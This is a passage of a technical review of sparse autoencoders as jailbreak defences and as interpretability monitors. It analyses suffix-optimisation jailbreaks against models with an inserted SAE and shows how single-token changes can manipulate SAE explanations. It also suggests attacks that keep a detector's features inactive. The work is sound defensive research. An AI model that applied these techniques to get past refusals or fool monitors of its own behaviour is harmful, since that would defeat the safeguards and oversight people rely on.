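Zhang and colleagues call the sparse features monosemantic, meaning each responds to one understandable thing. They suggest that these features keep the classes further apart, which makes a classifier less likely to fit wrong labels. In a related experiment, fine-tuning with non-negative features on a small part of the data gave lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation.

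These results are not evidence of adversarial robustness, because no attacker chose the wrong labels. Even when 90% of the labels are wrong, the correct label is the most common one in each class, with 10% of the images, while each of the 99 wrong labels has about 0.9%. A classifier that averages over many images can therefore recover the correct label. Zhang and colleagues also found that the sparse features helped on images with random noise, but that test involves no attacker either.

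### An SAE in the model's path

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Saiyed and colleagues tested two white-box attacks that append 20 tokens to such a request. One uses gradients to propose the tokens, while the other searches for them using the model's predictions but no gradients. As a defence, they inserted a ready-made SAE into one of the model's middle layers without changing the model's weights.

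The experiments used three Gemma models, two Llama models and one Mistral model, with about 218 harmful requests for each. When the attacker optimised the suffix against the model under test, the median success rate of the gradient attack fell from 55.0% without the SAE to 19.05% with it. The search attack's median fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

The results for each model give a less favourable picture. These are the success rates for the gradient attack, where a "transferred" suffix is one that the attacker optimised on the same model without the SAE:

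| Model | No SAE, no suffix | No SAE, own suffix | SAE, no suffix | SAE, transferred suffix | SAE, own suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
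| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

(The medians of these figures are 53.2% and 20.0%, close to the published ones.)

On the two smaller Gemma models, the attack succeeded three to four times as often when the attacker took the SAE into account. Even then, its success rate was about half the original, so the SAE still seemed to help.

On both Llama models, the attack aimed at the defended model succeeded less often than sending the request with no suffix. It also succeeded less often than a transferred suffix made by an attacker who ignored the SAE. SAP had the same symptom, and a better attack removed almost all of its apparent robustness.

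An attacker would use whatever works best, so we can take the highest success rate for each model with the SAE, which gives a median of 25.0% instead of about 20%. This is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since different suffixes may work on different requests.

The results for the search attack are even weaker evidence about the defence, because adding the attack's suffix made four of the six models without an SAE less likely to comply. The median success rate was 19.35% with the suffix and 25.6% without it. With the SAE and no suffix, the median was 13.1%, so the SAE roughly halved compliance whether or not there was an attack. The exception was Llama 8B, where inserting the SAE raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 18.8% to 26.1%. The SAE may have damaged whatever makes that model refuse.

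### Why working gradients don't rule out masking

Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking cannot explain their results, because the attacker can compute gradients through the SAE. But an attacker can compute gradients and still miss a weakness if the gradients point in unhelpful directions, as they do in k-WTA networks.

Saiyed and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the attack got stuck, which they call stagnation. The attacker tries to lower a loss that measures how far the model is from giving the harmful answer. With the SAE, this loss was higher, at 1.08 instead of 0.82 on Llama 8B and 0.61 instead of 0.38 on Gemma 9B. The gradients also changed less from one step to the next, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.50 on Llama 8B and 0.76 instead of 0.53 on Gemma 9B.

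They attribute it to a bottleneck, in which the sparse features leave the attacker fewer directions to exploit. On Llama 8B, the gradients occupied slightly fewer directions, with the average effective number falling from 1.88 to 1.72. On Gemma 9B, the change from 1.85 to 1.84 was not statistically significant. Even a clear drop would not show whether the model has fewer successful suffixes or whether they are harder to find.

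Jumps in the SAE's activation function could be one reason for the difficulty. The paper describes the encoder as a ReLU, but its SAEs for the Gemma models come from a collection that uses JumpReLU. With JumpReLU, a feature just below its threshold has zero gradient, so the gradient doesn't indicate that a small change would activate it. Choosing tokens by gradient is unreliable even without an SAE, because replacing a token is a large change and the gradient is only accurate for small ones.

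The longer attacks are the most revealing. Saiyed and colleagues increased the number of steps from 500 to 1,500 on 50 requests, but reported only transferred attacks:

| Suffix optimised on | Tested on | Gemma 9B, 500 → 1,500 steps | Llama 8B, 500 → 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without SAE | Model with SAE | 10.0% → 4.0% | 34.0% → 34.0% |
| Model with SAE | Model without SAE | 32.0% → 38.0% | 24.0% → 64.0% |

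The paper concludes from the first row that longer optimisation doesn't easily overcome the SAE. But in that row, the attackers spent the extra steps on a model without an SAE. In the second row, suffixes optimised through the SAE were still improving after 500 steps, at least against the original Llama model. All the main results stop at 500 steps, and the paper doesn't report how well the 1,500-step suffixes worked on the defended models they were optimised for.

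A better test would continue the attack until its success rate stops rising. It could also use BPDA and compute the gradient as if the SAE changed nothing, since the reconstruction is supposed to resemble the original activations. No independent replication or stronger attack on these SAE models appears to have been published by December 2026. Results on other defences give reason for caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences with carefully tuned attacks, most with a success rate above 90%.

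### Sparser features and earlier layers

If sparsity itself protects the models, sparser SAEs should protect them better. Saiyed and colleagues varied the average number of active features per token in Gemma 9B:

| Active features | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix from model without SAE, tested with SAE | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Suffix from model with SAE, tested without SAE | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

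Attacks on the model with the SAE succeeded steadily more often as more features were active. Llama 8B showed a weaker version of this trend, with success rising from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256. But these are again transferred attacks, and a sparser SAE usually reconstructs the activations less accurately, so the defended model differs more from the one on which the attacker optimised the suffix. Attacks would then transfer less well even if the sparser model were just as easy to attack directly.

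The layer experiments have the same limitation. In Gemma 9B, transferred suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE in layer 5, 51.4% with it in layer 35 and 77.3% without an SAE. In Llama 8B, the rate stayed below 1% up to layer 19 and rose to 7.3% at layer 23. Earlier placement did not always lower the rate in Qwen2.5-7B, which Saiyed and colleagues added for this comparison. The rate there was 31.6% at layer 3, zero at layer 7 and 59.6% at layer 23, compared with 58.8% without an SAE.

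The choice of SAE can matter as much as the choice of layer. In Llama 8B, transferred suffixes succeeded 22.5% of the time with the SAE used in the main experiment, but 0.5% of the time with a different SAE in the same layer. The second SAE came from another collection and had twice as many features, so it isn't clear what caused the difference.

A direct attack, which optimises the suffix through the SAE, is also reported for one layer of Qwen. With the SAE in layer 19, this attack succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a transferred suffix and 58.8% for the attack on the original model.

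### Protected or just damaged?

A model that has lost some of its abilities also gives fewer harmful answers. Saiyed and colleagues describe a trade-off between defence and usefulness, but they use "clean performance" to mean the response to harmful requests without a suffix. They report no test of general knowledge, instruction-following or text prediction, so we cannot tell how much of the lower attack success rate comes from a general loss of ability.

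Their black-box results make this more than a theoretical worry. They used 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts and judged the answers in three ways:

| How the answer counts as a success | Average without SAE | Average with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier finds it harmful | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard classifier finds it harmful | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| It contains no typical phrase of refusal | 96.0% | 96.9% |

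The SAE lowered success by seven percentage points according to one judge, by three according to another and not at all according to the third. The uncertainty ranges with and without the SAE overlap in every case. If the SAE made models refuse more often, the values in the last row of the table should have fallen, but that measure is crude and was too close to 100% to be very informative. A model that tries to comply but writes a vaguer or less coherent answer would produce the pattern in the table.

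Adversarial suffixes are also fragile, so many disturbances can break them. Saiyed and colleagues cite a defence that reduced the same gradient attack's success rate on another model from 94% to zero by adding random noise to the token embeddings. They don't compare the SAE with random noise that disturbs the activations equally, and that comparison would help to show whether sparse features matter.

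Delisle and Tan removed the one dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active features, the new SAEs did up to 44% less damage to their models than the old ones. Another useful comparison would be to insert the old and new versions into the same model and attack it. If sparsity provides the protection, both versions should resist attack about equally well, but if damage provides it, the new one should protect less.

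### Using the features without the bottleneck

SAE features can also help defend a model that keeps its original activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared how a model represents the words of a harmful request with and without a surrounding jailbreak. They selected the features that consistently differed and shifted them back towards their values without the jailbreak.

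After decoding, they added back everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If $s$ is the shift in the features, the new activations are

$$\tilde h=W_{\text{dec}}(z+s)+b_{\text{dec}}+(h-\hat h)=h+W_{\text{dec}}s.$$

The SAE cancels out, leaving a fixed vector added to the ordinary activations. The model stays as dense as before, and sparsity only helps to choose the vector.

Assogba and colleagues selected features using only five kinds of jailbreak. Across four models and thirteen kinds, their method balanced safety and usefulness better than a similar vector computed directly from the dense activations. When they applied their same-word comparison to dense activations, strengthening the intervention no longer made the model safer.

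Unlike Saiyed and colleagues, they measured whether the model's other abilities suffered. Knowledge was largely unaffected in most cases, but instruction-following got worse roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. Perhaps some of the features that respond to a jailbreak also help the model follow legitimate instructions.

The defence kept its advantage over dense steering when another language model rewrote the prompts for up to twenty rounds based on the target's answers. This attacker had no access to the added vector. A white-box attack would be easier to interpret here than with an inserted SAE, because adding a constant vector doesn't distort gradients.

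A similar idea works on images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a defence against typographic attacks, in which misleading words in a picture cause a wrong classification. Intervening on 495 of 49,152 SAE features beat the best earlier defence on one of three test sets and was competitive on the others. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. However, the test sets are fixed, so their attacks were not designed to get around the chosen features.

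### Changing the explanation but not the model's understanding

When researchers use an SAE to monitor a model, an attacker may want to change the SAE's output instead of the model's behavior. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on two Gemma models and Llama3-8B in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. An earlier version was titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*.

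Their attacker may replace or append a single token. The effect is measured by the concept overlap,

$$\frac{|I_k(z)\cap I_k(z')|}{k},$$

where $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ strongest features for the original text and $I_k(z')$ the same for the altered text. If two of the five strongest features stay the same, the overlap is 40%.

Changing one token reduced the overlap to between 20% and 30%. In another test, the attacker tried to imitate the features of an unrelated text and nearly doubled the overlap with it. The attacker could also manipulate single features, changing more than 60% of those selected in the main experiments and about 90% in the tests that tried to switch them off. Features that were almost never active usually could not be switched on.

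To check whether the model itself had changed, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its activations to recognise broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful or a news headline was about business. The attack raised the rate at which the classifiers missed these properties by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by less than two in most cases.

This comparison is somewhat uneven, because a classifier only has to recognise one broad property, while the overlap depends on dozens of detailed features. Changing one word in a ten-word sentence can change the details of its meaning, and an accurate SAE's features should then change too. Even when a language model replaced a word with a synonym, the overlap fell to about 70%. But the attacks changed the features much more, and a change in meaning doesn't easily explain why they came to resemble those of an unrelated text.

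### Stable answers and stable explanations

An attacker can change an SAE's explanation without changing the model's answer. Suppose a top-k SAE with $k=1$ has two features, A with direction (0.8, 0.6) and B with direction (0.8, −0.6). For the activations (2.5, 0.01), A has a strength of 2.006 and B has a strength of 1.994, so the SAE keeps only A. If an attacker changes the activations to (2.5, −0.01), the SAE keeps only B. The model's answer stays the same if the rest of the model uses only the first number.

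An attack can also change the model's answer without changing the explanation. If the activations include a third number that none of the features represents, an attacker can change it freely and the explanation will stay the same, but the model still receives that number and may give a different answer. An attacker could make such changes within the variation that Delisle and Tan's SAEs failed to reconstruct.

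Inserting the SAE reverses both cases. The change to the third number no longer has any effect, because the reconstruction leaves it out. The switch from A to B now changes the reconstruction from (1.60, 1.20) to (1.60, −1.20). This turns a difference of 0.02 in the second number into one of 2.41, which will affect any later layer that uses this number. An attack that would have changed only the explanation can now change the answer, so the fragility that Li and colleagues found is a reason to test inserted SAEs with stronger attacks.

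Elimadi cites studies from 2020 and 2021 in which training networks to give robust explanations also supported robust classification. Those studies mostly explained a network by its sensitivity to the input rather than by SAE features, and standard SAE training doesn't include altered inputs.

Explanations can also be unstable without an attacker. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much removing each one harmed the model. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run. In Gemma-2-9B, where the enormous activations dominate less, about nine in ten had a match. Training on activations without the dominant direction raised the share of matches to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. This makes explanations more repeatable, but Delisle and Tan did not test whether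 it makes them harder to manipulate.

Monitoring systems depend on this second kind of stability. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents a detector that uses SAE features to recognise adversarial inputs to vision-language models. The detector performed well even on unfamiliar data and attacks. A harder test would be an attack designed to fool the model while keeping the detector's features inactive.
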